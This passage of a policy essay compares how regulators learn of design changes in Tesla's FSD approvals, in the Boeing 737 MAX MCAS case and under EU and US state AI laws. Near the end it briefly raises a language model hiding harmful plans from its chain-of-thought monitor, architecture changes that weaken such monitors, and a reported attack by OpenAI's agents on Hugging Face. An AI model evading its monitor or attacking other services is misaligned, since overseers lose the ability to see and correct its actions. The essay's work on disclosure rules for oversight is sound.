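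If the manufacturer concludes that the approval is affected, it must notify the authority that granted it. The authority may find that the existing approval still covers the car. Otherwise it can extend the approval, often after more tests, or require a new one. Zastrow (2021), in slides for the carmaker Stellantis, mentions only an extension or a new approval as results of an update that affects the approval, but the existing approval can also still cover the car, as it did in Tesla's case.

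The switch from modular software to end-to-end learning would probably trigger a notice, because the approval file for a driver-assistance system describes its components and how they connect, and that description would become wrong. Later redesigns are easier to miss. Suppose a manufacturer replaces the part of the network that interprets camera images, as Tesla did in version 15. The driver sees the same functions, and a file that mentions "a neural network that detects road users" is still accurate. Experts could disagree about whether last year's track tests still cover the car, but the manufacturer decides, and it wants to release the update.

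Users get less information than the authority. Before an over-the-air update, the manufacturer must tell them the update's purpose, any changes to the vehicle's functions, how long installation will take, which functions will be unavailable meanwhile, and how to install it safely. Afterwards, it must tell them whether the update succeeded. It doesn't have to tell them about the software's design, so Tesla went further than Regulation 156 requires when it told American customers that a network had replaced 300,000 lines of code.

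UN officials are still adjusting the reporting duties. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* summarises a task-force proposal to stop requiring manufacturers to declare each software version change as it happens, on the grounds that they would declare versions under the individual technical regulations instead.

### What the rules on driving software add

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers systems that steer and brake while the driver remains responsible. The manufacturer must document the system's design and safety concept, pass an audit of how it manages safety, and put the car through track and road tests. Once the cars are in use, it must notify the authority of safety-critical events and report at least once a year.

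Amendments have since widened what these systems may do, for example by letting them begin some manoeuvres themselves. The next set, the 02 series, would go further. In April 2026, the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, wrote in *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) that Tesla's system appeared to exceed even those forthcoming rules. In November, Salisbury (2026) still wrote in *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe* that the 02 series could make approval possible in the EU and Britain.

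EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers cars that need no supervising driver. It requires something close to a safety case, in which the manufacturer describes its safety concept, analyses the hazards and shows that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must also have a safety management system that covers the vehicle's whole life, and must report safety-relevant events from the road. A UN regulation on automated driving, agreed in draft in January 2026, takes a similar approach and uses the term "safety case". American carmakers criticised this draft for its paperwork.

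Under these rules, regulators examine a design closely when a manufacturer first applies for approval. For later changes, they rely on the approval file and Regulation 156, and therefore on the manufacturer's view of what matters.

### Tesla's approval in the Netherlands

FSD (Supervised) did things that existing European rules did not allow, so Tesla sought approval under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which covers new technology. Under this article, one country can grant a provisional approval that is valid within its borders. According to Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), that approval then starts an EU procedure, and other countries can meanwhile decide whether to recognise it. Tesla applied to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, which approved the system on 10 April 2026 after more than 18 months of testing. Tesla had to meet more than 400 requirements, according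 to The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026).

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published after questions in the Dutch parliament in June, describes the approval work in unusual detail. RDW made more than 1,000 test runs of its own and tested for over 3,000 hours, on tracks and public roads. It also used data from 1.8 million km of European driving, checked how Tesla had collected the data, and compared the test cars with recent Teslas that lacked the system. After approval, it changed Tesla's reporting from yearly to monthly.

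The authority, RDW, became more cautious in its conclusion. In April, it called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems" because the system monitors the driver so strictly, but in June it wrote "at least as safe".

By June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million km using the system without what RDW calls "relevant incidents", a term it does not define there. In late November, TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026) reported that RDW had still not needed to intervene. By the 3/*N* formula, the June figure is compatible with as many as one relevant incident every 8 million km, or 5 million miles, which is about the rate of major collisions Tesla reports in North America. The distance driven is far too short to draw conclusions about deaths, since at the American death rate 24 million km would produce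 an average of 0.16 deaths.

RDW seems to have been less interested in Tesla's updates than in how its cars drove. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) describes emails that Reuters obtained. When Tesla resisted a meeting about its over-the-air updates, an RDW employee replied that the authority did not want to "dive too deep in technical details" and did not question Tesla's process. RDW may have had a good reason, such as having already audited that process. Even so, Regulation 156 leaves so much to the manufacturer's procedures that they deserve at least as much attention as the car.

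In the emails, Tesla also disputes a bill of €365,000 for five months of RDW's work and argues that its own test reports should be enough without an inspector present. RDW offered to watch part of the tests remotely. The Reuters investigation, carried by Claims Journal as *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), reports that five experts on autonomous-vehicle regulation saw reasons to doubt RDW's impartiality. RDW replied that contact with a manufacturer is routine and does not compromise its independence.

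Seven traffic-safety researchers told Reuters that Tesla's European study could not support its claims about crashes. Tesla had too few European miles to compare crash rates, so it used measures such as hard braking, honking and infrequent use of the indicators instead. According to *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret* (Kirkham and Mannes, 2026), the Dutch vehicle regulator, RDW, says it did not rely on Tesla's statistics. RDW has kept its reasoning confidential, so outsiders can judge how much effort it put into its review but not how good the review was. This secrecy matters beyond the Netherlands because regulators in other countries are relying heavily on RDW's work.

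The clearest public example of a reported software change came from Tesla in November. The version of its FSD system that RDW approved in April let drivers set the car to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. In September, ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) called on the Commission and member states to reject the function. Germany said it would vote for EU-wide approval if Tesla renamed the system and cut the margin to 10%. Afonso (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that Tesla then asked RDW to approve a package of changes.

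The Dutch vehicle regulator, RDW, approved Tesla's changes to FSD in Europe on 3 November. According to 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), the margin is now capped at 10% and resets to zero whenever the car starts, and the product is called Tesla Assisted Driving. RDW found that the changes would not harm the way the car drives and that the existing approval needed no amendment. It also informed the nine other countries that had recognised the approval.

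On 16 November, RDW approved a further change, which requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel above 130 km/h (San Vicente, *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD*, 2026). Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* reports that the Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make more safety-related changes before any EU-wide approval. Member states may vote on 15 December (ETSC, *Q&A*, 2026). Approval would require support from at least 15 countries with 65% of the EU's population.

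### American investigations after release

Tesla did not need anyone's approval to send version 12 of its driver-assistance software to American customers in early 2024. NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, learns about driver-assistance and automated-driving systems mainly from crashes. Under a standing order from June 2021, companies must report serious crashes in which such a system was active within the preceding 30 seconds. NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025, so companies no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash merely because the car was towed. They must still report those involving a death, an airbag deployment or a collision with a pedestrian, among other cases.

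The reports include the software version, though the public copies usually omit it as confidential. They don't include the miles driven on each version, so NHTSA can count the crashes on a new design but can't calculate a crash rate from the reports. The reports can also be late. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into why Tesla had filed many of them months after the crash. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection that it said it had fixed.

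Three investigations show what the agency has learned this way:

| Opened | Subject | Cars covered at opening | Known at opening | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system, at emergency scenes | 765,000 | 11 crashes, 1 death | Recall of 2 million cars in December 2023; NHTSA began reviewing the remedy in April 2024 |
| October 2024 | FSD in fog, glare and dust | 2.4 million | 4 crashes, 1 death | More detailed engineering analysis from March 2026, covering about 3.2 million cars |
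| October 2025 | FSD running red lights and entering the wrong lane | 2.9 million | 58 incidents, 14 of them with crashes or fires | About 80 incidents known by December 2025 |

When NHTSA opened its 2024 investigation, it announced that it would examine which updates might have affected FSD's performance in poor visibility, when and why Tesla had made them, and how Tesla had assessed their effect on safety. A change report would have contained much of this information, but NHTSA asked for it only after a pedestrian had died in November 2023. Customers did not yet have version 12 at the time of the death, so NHTSA began with evidence about the earlier design and had to find out how far it applied to version 12.

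Investigators also depend on problems that leave a record, and a driver who brakes in time may never file a complaint. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) describes a US congressman asking NHTSA in September whether Tesla's driver monitoring works at all. European law requires a manufacturer to answer that question before the first sale.

### California, Britain and China

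California requires permits for vehicles that drive themselves without human supervision. Companies must report collisions within ten days, and a company that carries the public without a driver needs approval before it expands the range of roads, speeds or weather in which its vehicles operate. In April 2025 the state proposed adding a safety case to the application. But companies need approval mainly for changes in where and how the car drives, so a company that replaces its planner and keeps to the same streets may not need it. The rules don't cover FSD (Supervised) because a driver supervises it.

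A permit gives a regulator leverage over a company that is not candid. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because officials said the company had not at first shown them the full video. Cruise later agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over crash reports that left out the dragging.

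Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company responsible for a self-driving vehicle commits a crime if it gives the authorities false or misleading safety information or withholds information it had to provide. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or 14 if the offence is linked to a death or serious injury. Senior managers can also be liable. The government plans to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, so the offences have no track record. They are also aimed at concealment, so a company that took reasonable care and sincerely judged a redesign irrelevant would probably have a defence.

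China comes closest to a general duty of advance notice. Under rules that two ministries issued in February 2025, carmakers must file an over-the-air update with the industry ministry before they release it. If the update changes the technical parameters under which the ministry approved the car for sale, the carmaker must first get approval for that change. Updates that add automated driving need separate permission, and carmakers may not use an update to hide a defect that calls for a recall.

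A month after the rules appeared, three people died in a Xiaomi SU7 that had been using driver assistance shortly before it crashed. That September, Xiaomi recalled about 117,000 cars to improve how the system handled extreme situations. The software was already on the road when the rules took effect, so the crash is not a fair test of them. But the recall does show that China does not rely on filings alone.

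### What early review caught, and what it cost

In October 2020, Tesla gave some American drivers software that could roll slowly through stop signs, which is illegal. It recalled the feature from about 54,000 cars in early 2022, after talks with NHTSA. In Europe, RDW reviewed FSD for 18 months and approved a setting for driving 50% over the speed limit. Tesla withdrew the setting about seven months later. Both features were deliberate settings that anyone could read on a feature list, but RDW's advance review did not stop the European one.

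A second round of review stopped it. This round involved governments whose votes Tesla still needed and a campaign group that said publicly what was wrong. If the EU system had required only notice, Germany could still have objected, but Tesla would have had much less reason to listen. The case therefore supports requiring permission more than notification. It also supports having several reviewers, since the first had spent a year and a half working closely with Tesla.

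There is no public case in which a vehicle authority was told about a redesign inside a driving network and found a fault that road data would have missed. RDW's confidential files may contain one. Tesla presumably changed its software during those 18 months, perhaps because of RDW's tests. But the published record can't confirm that, and nobody can infer it from the quiet months since April, because the Dutch fleet is small and RDW chose what to count.

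Volkswagen's emissions fraud is a reason to keep both kinds of check. Its diesel cars passed type approval in Germany with software that recognised the test and reduced emissions during it. Researchers in the United States exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. An authority that reviews only a manufacturer's description will miss anything omitted from it.

Delay is the main drawback of advance review, and RDW's figures allow a rough estimate of its effect. Dutch cars covered 24 million km in about ten weeks, so in 18 months they might cover 190 million km, or nearly 120 million miles. Suppose Tesla's North American collision rate applied in the Netherlands, and FSD had 40 to 69% fewer major collisions than manually driven Teslas, as Tesla claims. The delay would then have led to between 15 and 50 additional major collisions. This is closer to an upper limit than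 a best guess, because Tesla's comparison probably overstates FSD's safety benefit and Dutch roads are safer than American ones. If the early software was worse than Tesla claimed, the delay may have prevented crashes.

That estimate is for approving a new kind of product, and reviewing a change to an approved one can be much quicker. Tesla had offered to rename the system by 7 October, according to Stan (2026), in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*, and RDW cleared the new name and the lower speed margin within four weeks. A redesigned network would take longer to assess than a speed setting, but a duty only to notify the authority of the redesign need not delay its release.

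## What aircraft regulators learn when a design changes

Aircraft manufacturers work under stricter rules than carmakers. An airliner needs a type certificate, aviation's version of type approval, and every later design change needs some form of approval too. Boeing followed these rules for the 737 MAX, but the officials who set its pilot training didn't learn of a software change that contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

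### How aviation sorts changes

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States. Its European counterpart, EASA, has parallel rules with almost the same section numbers. According to an FAA presentation, the guidance on changed products is harmonised with that of EASA, Canada and Brazil.

| Question | US rule | EU rule | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the change minor or major? | 21.93 | 21.A.91 | A minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness. Any other change is major. |
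| Must the aircraft meet the latest standards? | 21.101 | 21.A.101 | Yes, in the areas that change and those the change affects, unless an exception applies. |
| Does it need a new type certificate? | 21.19 | 21.A.19 | Yes, if the change is so extensive that the regulator would have to investigate almost the whole design again. |

The American rules, in eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, require a manufacturer that wants to make a major change to send the FAA data about it and show that the change complies. A minor change can go ahead under a method the FAA has already accepted, before the manufacturer sends the FAA any description of it. The manufacturer initially decides whether a change is major or minor, much as a carmaker decides whether an update affects its approval.

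The most common exception to the latest standards is for changes that are not "significant". A change is automatically significant if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold, which is close to asking whether the old safety case still applies. The FAA must also consider each change together with earlier ones, which partly addresses the problem of companies splitting a redesign into pieces. When the agency rewrote the rule, it explained that manufacturers were producing fewer new designs and repeatedly changing old ones (FAA, 2000). It later wrote in *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) that these small changes had added up to significant differences from the original aircraft.

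eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate* leaves the FAA to judge whether a design change is extensive enough to require a new certificate. Under an internal FAA order, a change is that extensive when the methods used to show the old design's compliance no longer work for the new one. By that test, a car whose maker replaced its planning rules with an end-to-end network might well need a new certificate. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that the FAA's guidance concentrated on large structural changes and did not treat changes in software or crew duties as grounds for a new certificate.

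An aircraft's certificate can last for decades. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967. Boeing applied in 2012 to amend that certificate for the MAX, the twelfth derivative, and received approval in March 2017. The review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules in deciding that the MAX didn't need a new certificate.

### Boeing staff who act for the FAA

The manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking. American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified private organisations, and Boeing has a unit whose engineers decide on the FAA's behalf whether parts of a design comply. The Joint Authorities Technical Review counted about 1,500 people in this unit. The FAA office that oversaw the unit had 45 people, including 24 engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme.

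The FAA at first let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the MAX's certification plans, and it delegated more as the project went on. It originally kept responsibility for the safety documents covering the flight-control software involved in the crashes, but later delegated those too.

Aviation authorities around the world delegate work like this to get expertise they could not afford to employ. The review criticized the FAA for knowing too little about the software to judge whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate, but it did not object to delegation itself. It also reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who acted for the FAA, and company procedures that discouraged them from taking problems directly to the agency.

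Delegation therefore depends on manufacturers telling the FAA about design changes. The FAA has to choose which systems to examine itself, and it can't choose well if a system has become more dangerous since the agency last heard about it.

### How MCAS changed

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and they changed how the aircraft handles. Its nose tended to pitch up in a high-speed wind-up turn, a tightening corkscrew that pilots fly in certification tests but not with passengers. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

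At first, MCAS could act only between about Mach 0.6 and 0.8. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also handled unacceptably near a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended the range down to about Mach 0.2, low enough to include take-off and landing. Boeing also let MCAS move the stabiliser up to about 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of about 0.6. Engineers extended the speed range by adding values to a table in the software.

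Boeing analysed what would happen if MCAS failed, but only for Revision C of the software requirements, when the table held only high-speed values. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of MCAS after Revision C. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case, so it concluded that adding low speeds did not require a new assessment.

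Several assumptions in the old analysis were worth re-examining. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds of a malfunction. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move it about 1.1 degrees, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily correct. If the pilot did not intervene, the later version would keep moving the stabiliser for about nine seconds. It could then activate again, but Boeing judged repeated activations no worse than one because it expected the crew to undo each activation before the next. The four-second figure came from FAA guidance. The review found no studies supporting that guidance, and several in which pilots took much longer.

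The analysis also relied on certain flight conditions being rare. Boeing had to show that the chance of a hazardous MCAS failure was no more than one in ten million. It multiplied the chance of the system failing by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in a certain part of its flight range, so the system itself could fail as often as once in 10,000. The review objected that the one-in-a-thousand figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests. The calculation also works only if a failure is not hazardous outside that part of the range. If a failure can be hazardous in ordinary flight, the one-in-a-thousand factor rises to nearly one, and the system has to be about a thousand times more reliable.

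Boeing had to examine the parts it changed and any parts those changes affected. The angle-of-attack sensor fell into neither group, even though its readings affected MCAS, which did not compare readings from several sensors before acting. Preliminary evidence suggested that this interaction contributed to both crashes. The review recommended that manufacturers also examine "areas affecting a change".

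### Who knew about the wider range

Two groups at the FAA needed to know about MCAS. One decided whether the aircraft met safety standards, and the other, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much training pilots would need to move from the old 737 to the MAX.

The training decision was worth a lot of money. Pilots could complete "Level B" training on a tablet in a few hours, whereas "Level D" required a full flight simulator. One of Boeing's objectives in designing the MAX was to need no more than Level B, according to the statement of facts the company accepted in its 2021 agreement with the Department of Justice. In a 2014 email, one of its technical pilots worried about being blamed for losing Level B and costing Boeing "tens of millions of dollars".

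The same statement gives the sequence of events:

- In June 2015, Boeing told the training group that MCAS could activate only in a high-speed wind-up turn. Boeing widened the range afterwards.
- In August 2016, the training group provisionally chose Level B, assuming no significant changes to the aircraft's systems. It did not know that Boeing had already changed MCAS.
- In November 2016, the chief technical pilot noticed MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)".
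- That month and again in January 2017, he asked the training group to delete MCAS from its report on the grounds that it operated outside the normal range of flight. The group agreed, still believing the 2015 description.
- In July 2017, the FAA published the report without MCAS. Airlines' manuals and training materials, which drew on it, left MCAS out too.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review reports that Boeing's draft operating manual for flight crews included MCAS until someone removed it in early 2016, around the time of Revision D. No formal process required safety, training and human-factors specialists to agree to the deletion. The FAA doesn't approve that manual, although it contains most of the procedures pilots use.

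It is harder to establish what the FAA's airworthiness staff knew. The Department of Justice states that Boeing told them about the wider range. The review found that Boeing had not added the expansion to its certification plans or some of its safety documents, and that descriptions of MCAS were scattered across several files. Both accounts can be true, since Boeing may have briefed some officials in person, while anyone who relied on the documents would have seen the old system. The review team had no access to the contents of the briefings, so it could not determine how much they covered.

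Boeing's engineers also had an honest reason to think MCAS was unremarkable, since a military tanker based on the 767 already used a version of it. But the review team thought the differences on the MAX were important enough for Boeing to highlight. The team believed that if the FAA's technical staff had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have asked for further analysis, and their involvement would probably have led to a safer design. The team had the benefit of hindsight, but it included experienced regulators who had seen the documents.

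### Two crashes and an unfinished argument about blame

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea shortly after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. The United States grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, the model involved in both crashes, three days later.

The FAA's training group learned about the wider range after the first MAX crash, and on 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual that told crews what to do if the stabiliser moved on its own. The aircraft kept flying for another four months. Earlier disclosure would have given the FAA a chance to demand a better design before anyone flew the MAX, but late disclosure did not prevent the second crash, even though the FAA had the power to ground the fleet.

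Democratic staff in Congress drew on an estimated 600,000 pages of records and blamed both Boeing and the FAA in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Both had suggested that the certification complied with the rules, which the staff took as evidence that the rules were "fundamentally flawed". JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists a culture of concealment among the five main factors the staff identified. According to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, they found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots. The committee's Republicans called the report partisan, but the international review supports its central findings about missing information.

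The criminal case concerned only the training group. In January 2021, prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, and Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion in return for deferred prosecution. A jury acquitted the former chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022, so Boeing's account of his intentions was never proved against him. As the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) recounts, the Justice Department announced in 2024 that Boeing had breached its agreement, but agreed a year later not to prosecute if Boeing paid $1.1 billion and took remedial measures.

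A judge dismissed the charge in November 2025, writing that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" but that he couldn't block it merely because he disagreed (Fortune, 2025). The Fifth Circuit appeals court rejected the families' challenge in March 2026 and refused to rehear it in May (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Prosecutors can bring the charge again if Boeing breaks the new agreement.

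### The duty Congress added

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers of large airliners to submit "safety critical information" to the FAA, even where the FAA has delegated the certification work. FAA's *Classification of Type Design Changes That Would Materially Alter Safety Critical Information*, a draft policy, quotes the definition. It covers:

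- the design, purpose and failure modes of any system that can change the flight path or airspeed without a command from the crew
- similar details of autopilots and automatic throttles
- any failure or operating condition that the manufacturer expects to have hazardous or catastrophic results
- any handling problem that breaks the rules unless software corrects it
- the safety assessments of these systems, and of any other part whose failure could be that serious

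MCAS falls under the first and fourth items, which Congress evidently wrote with MCAS in mind. The manufacturer must also disclose any new information or any change in "design or analysis" that would materially alter what it has already submitted. Because the duty covers analysis, a manufacturer that discovered pilots need ten seconds to respond instead of four would have to report it even if the aircraft had not changed.

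In the draft policy, the FAA reasons that this kind of design change can't be minor, since safety-critical information concerns airworthiness by definition. A manufacturer could no longer approve such a change first and send the data later. The FAA would also require Boeing's unit and others like it to update their procedures within six months.

The Act also requires the FAA to ensure that pilots' manuals describe any system that can change the flight path by itself and explain how to respond if it fails. A manufacturer that knowingly breaks these duties faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. One Boeing pilot thought Level B was worth tens of millions, so the penalty alone would not remove the temptation to keep quiet. Fraud charges and the threat of losing a certificate are much stronger deterrents.

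There is little public evidence about how well the duty has worked. The Act also set up an expert panel, which reported in February 2024 on Boeing's safety culture and its delegated unit. The panel found that Boeing's restructuring of the unit had reduced interference from managers, but that retaliation was still possible. It didn't measure whether manufacturers were disclosing more changes, or whether the FAA had altered any design as a result. Good evidence would include the number of disclosures, how quickly the right specialists saw them, and what the specialists asked for.

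### Machine learning in the cockpit

Neither the FAA nor EASA has much experience certifying machine learning, and both have started with the easier case of models that stay fixed once in service. EASA's 2024 concept paper covers models that developers train and freeze before approval, but not those that keep learning in flight. The FAA's AI roadmap, also from 2024, makes the same distinction between "learned" and "learning" systems. EASA published more detailed proposals for comment in November 2025.

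If a model is frozen at approval, retraining it is a design change, which the manufacturer has to classify as minor or major like any other. That distinction fits retraining poorly. Retraining can alter every weight in a network with no appreciable effect on its behaviour, or leave its average performance the same while making the network worse in one dangerous situation. To justify calling the change minor, the manufacturer would need to test the model in such situations, and it might not know which ones to test.

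This approach could suit a system that recognises runways in camera images, because such a system may need retraining only occasionally. The approach would be a heavy burden for a company that retrains a driving network several times a year, unless the regulator agreed in advance which tests would be enough.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Aircraft change slowly. Boeing spent almost five years getting the MAX certified, and an American application to change a large airliner remains valid for five years. Tesla released several redesigned versions of its driving software in less time. An AI regulator that copied the FAA's procedures would often still be reviewing one version when the next was ready.

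Aviation also has standards that engineers broadly agree on, though they dispute some of the numbers. Critics could challenge Boeing's use of the one-in-a-thousand factor because the target of one in ten million was well known. No comparable figure exists for how often a language model may hide a harmful plan from its monitor, so a regulator that learned of an architecture change would have less to judge the new model against.

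Other lessons do not depend on settled standards. Boeing expanded MCAS by adding values to a table, much as a developer can add loops to a looped model by changing a setting. The problem with the angle-of-attack sensor also has a parallel. If a developer adds loops to a model but does not change its chain-of-thought monitor, an engineer might see no reason to retest the monitor, even though it may now miss reasoning it used to catch.

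Boeing already had a duty to disclose changes to the MAX, though the case is sometimes used as an example of what happens without one. The company had to submit data on major changes, and its technical pilots understood that they were responsible for telling the training group about relevant changes to the flight controls. The information still failed to reach people who needed it, partly because documents were scattered and two FAA groups had separate reporting lines. Another reason was that an honest update might have triggered expensive training. AI companies would face a similar temptation if reporting a change could delay a release, so penalties and access to internal records would matter as well as the duty to disclose.

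The FAA at least had an approved design to compare the new one with. The 2020 Act requires manufacturers to report changes that would materially alter their earlier submissions. Most language models have no approved design or earlier submissions, so a law modelled on the Act would first have to require developers to describe their existing systems.

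## Can a law define which changes must be reported?

The European Union's AI Act already requires companies that offer general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to keep technical documentation of each model's architecture and number of parameters. The documentation must also explain the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, and companies must keep it up to date. These duties began in August 2025.

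But the company has to show the file only to a regulator that asks. After an architecture change, it updates the file but doesn't have to tell the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The entry on architecture can also be very short. The standard form in the EU's code of practice recommends about 20 words and gives "a transformer architecture" as an example, a description that fits both looped and ordinary transformers.

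The Act uses the term "substantial modification" in a separate set of rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider assesses whether it meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. A later change is a substantial modification if the provider didn't plan for it in that assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The provider then has to repeat the assessment, which it carries out itself for most kinds of high-risk system. Cars largely fall outside these rules because the EU regulates them through type approval.

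A third European test covers companies that modify someone else's general-purpose model. Under guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, such a company takes on a provider's duties if its modification uses more than one-third of the computation that went into training the original. A company that adds loops to the model with 5% of the original computation stays far below this threshold, while one that uses 40% to train the same design on more text of the same kind crosses it. The test is easy to apply, but the size of a training run is a poor guide to whether the old safety evidence still holds.

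### Model Reports under the European code

Developers of the most powerful models have further duties, and many, including OpenAI, have agreed to meet them by following the code of practice. By the time a signatory releases such a model in the EU, it must give the AI Office a Model Report with a high-level description of the model's architecture and of how the model differs from others the company has on the market. No other AI rule in force comes as close to requiring developers to report architecture changes.

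The company must also explain in the report why it considers the model's risks acceptable, and list foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that the company has to update the report when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has "materially undermined" the justification. The code's examples include giving the model new tools and increasing its inference compute, the computation it uses while answering. Running more loops increases inference compute, so the code covers that change too.

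If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the update before releasing the changed model. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. But the company decides whether a change has weakened its justification. Kwon and Casper point out that a series of small changes may never trigger an update if the company judges each one immaterial.

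Constantin writes that the code turns the 2025 request for reports on monitorability into a filing to the AI Office. If OpenAI followed the code when it released GPT-6 Astra in Europe, the AI Office has had a description of Astra's architecture since the launch, while the public still has none. But a high-level description might not include the number of loops, and the code doesn't require any particular measurement of hidden reasoning.

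The EU also requires reports of serious incidents. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) write in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI told the AI Office about its agents' attack on Hugging Face. They argue that the law covered this incident but may not cover future ones. Incidents are easier to recognize than weakened justifications, but a report of an incident may come only after the harm has happened.

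### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard, since developers operate the same models everywhere.

| State | Signed | Takes effect | Deadline for most incident reports | Outside audit |
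|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days | None |
| New York (RAISE Act) | December 2025; amended text in March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | None |
| Illinois (SB 315) | July 2026 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | 72 hours | Every year |

Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act on the condition that lawmakers amend it, and that the amended text closely follows California's law. Illinois was the first of the three states to require outside audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

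All three laws require a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Under the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, every developer must give its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A California State Assembly analysis shows that lawmakers deliberately narrowed SB 53 in this way so that smaller developers would have less to report.

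California's requirement applied to Astra because it was a new model, but architecture is not on the list of required contents, so OpenAI did not have to mention loops. A developer can also meet the requirement with a system card. OpenAI would have to disclose the loss of monitorability only if it formed part of the company's own assessment of catastrophic risk.

The report also comes late, because the three enacted laws let a developer design, train and test a model with a new architecture before having to publish any report on it. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have required safety procedures before training. The law firm ZwillGen lists these among the stricter requirements that SB 53 left out.

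From 1 January 2027, New York will also require a large developer to have a registration statement on file that gives its names, addresses, main owners and three contact people. The developer must renew the statement whenever this information changes materially, so the state could learn of a new contact person sooner than a new architecture.

New York's regulator could close this gap without a new statute. The RAISE Act lets it consider more reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, and these could include a question about architecture. The office that will run the scheme opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and a week later the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

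There is no federal equivalent. Merken and Scarcella's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026) found no general federal duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that hasn't yet caused concrete harm, let alone a change in design. Public companies must disclose cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors, and Congress is considering bills that would go further. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. According to Chambers' *Fintech 2026*, a December 2025 executive order directed agencies to prepare recommendations for overriding some state AI laws.

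### Who decides what is substantial

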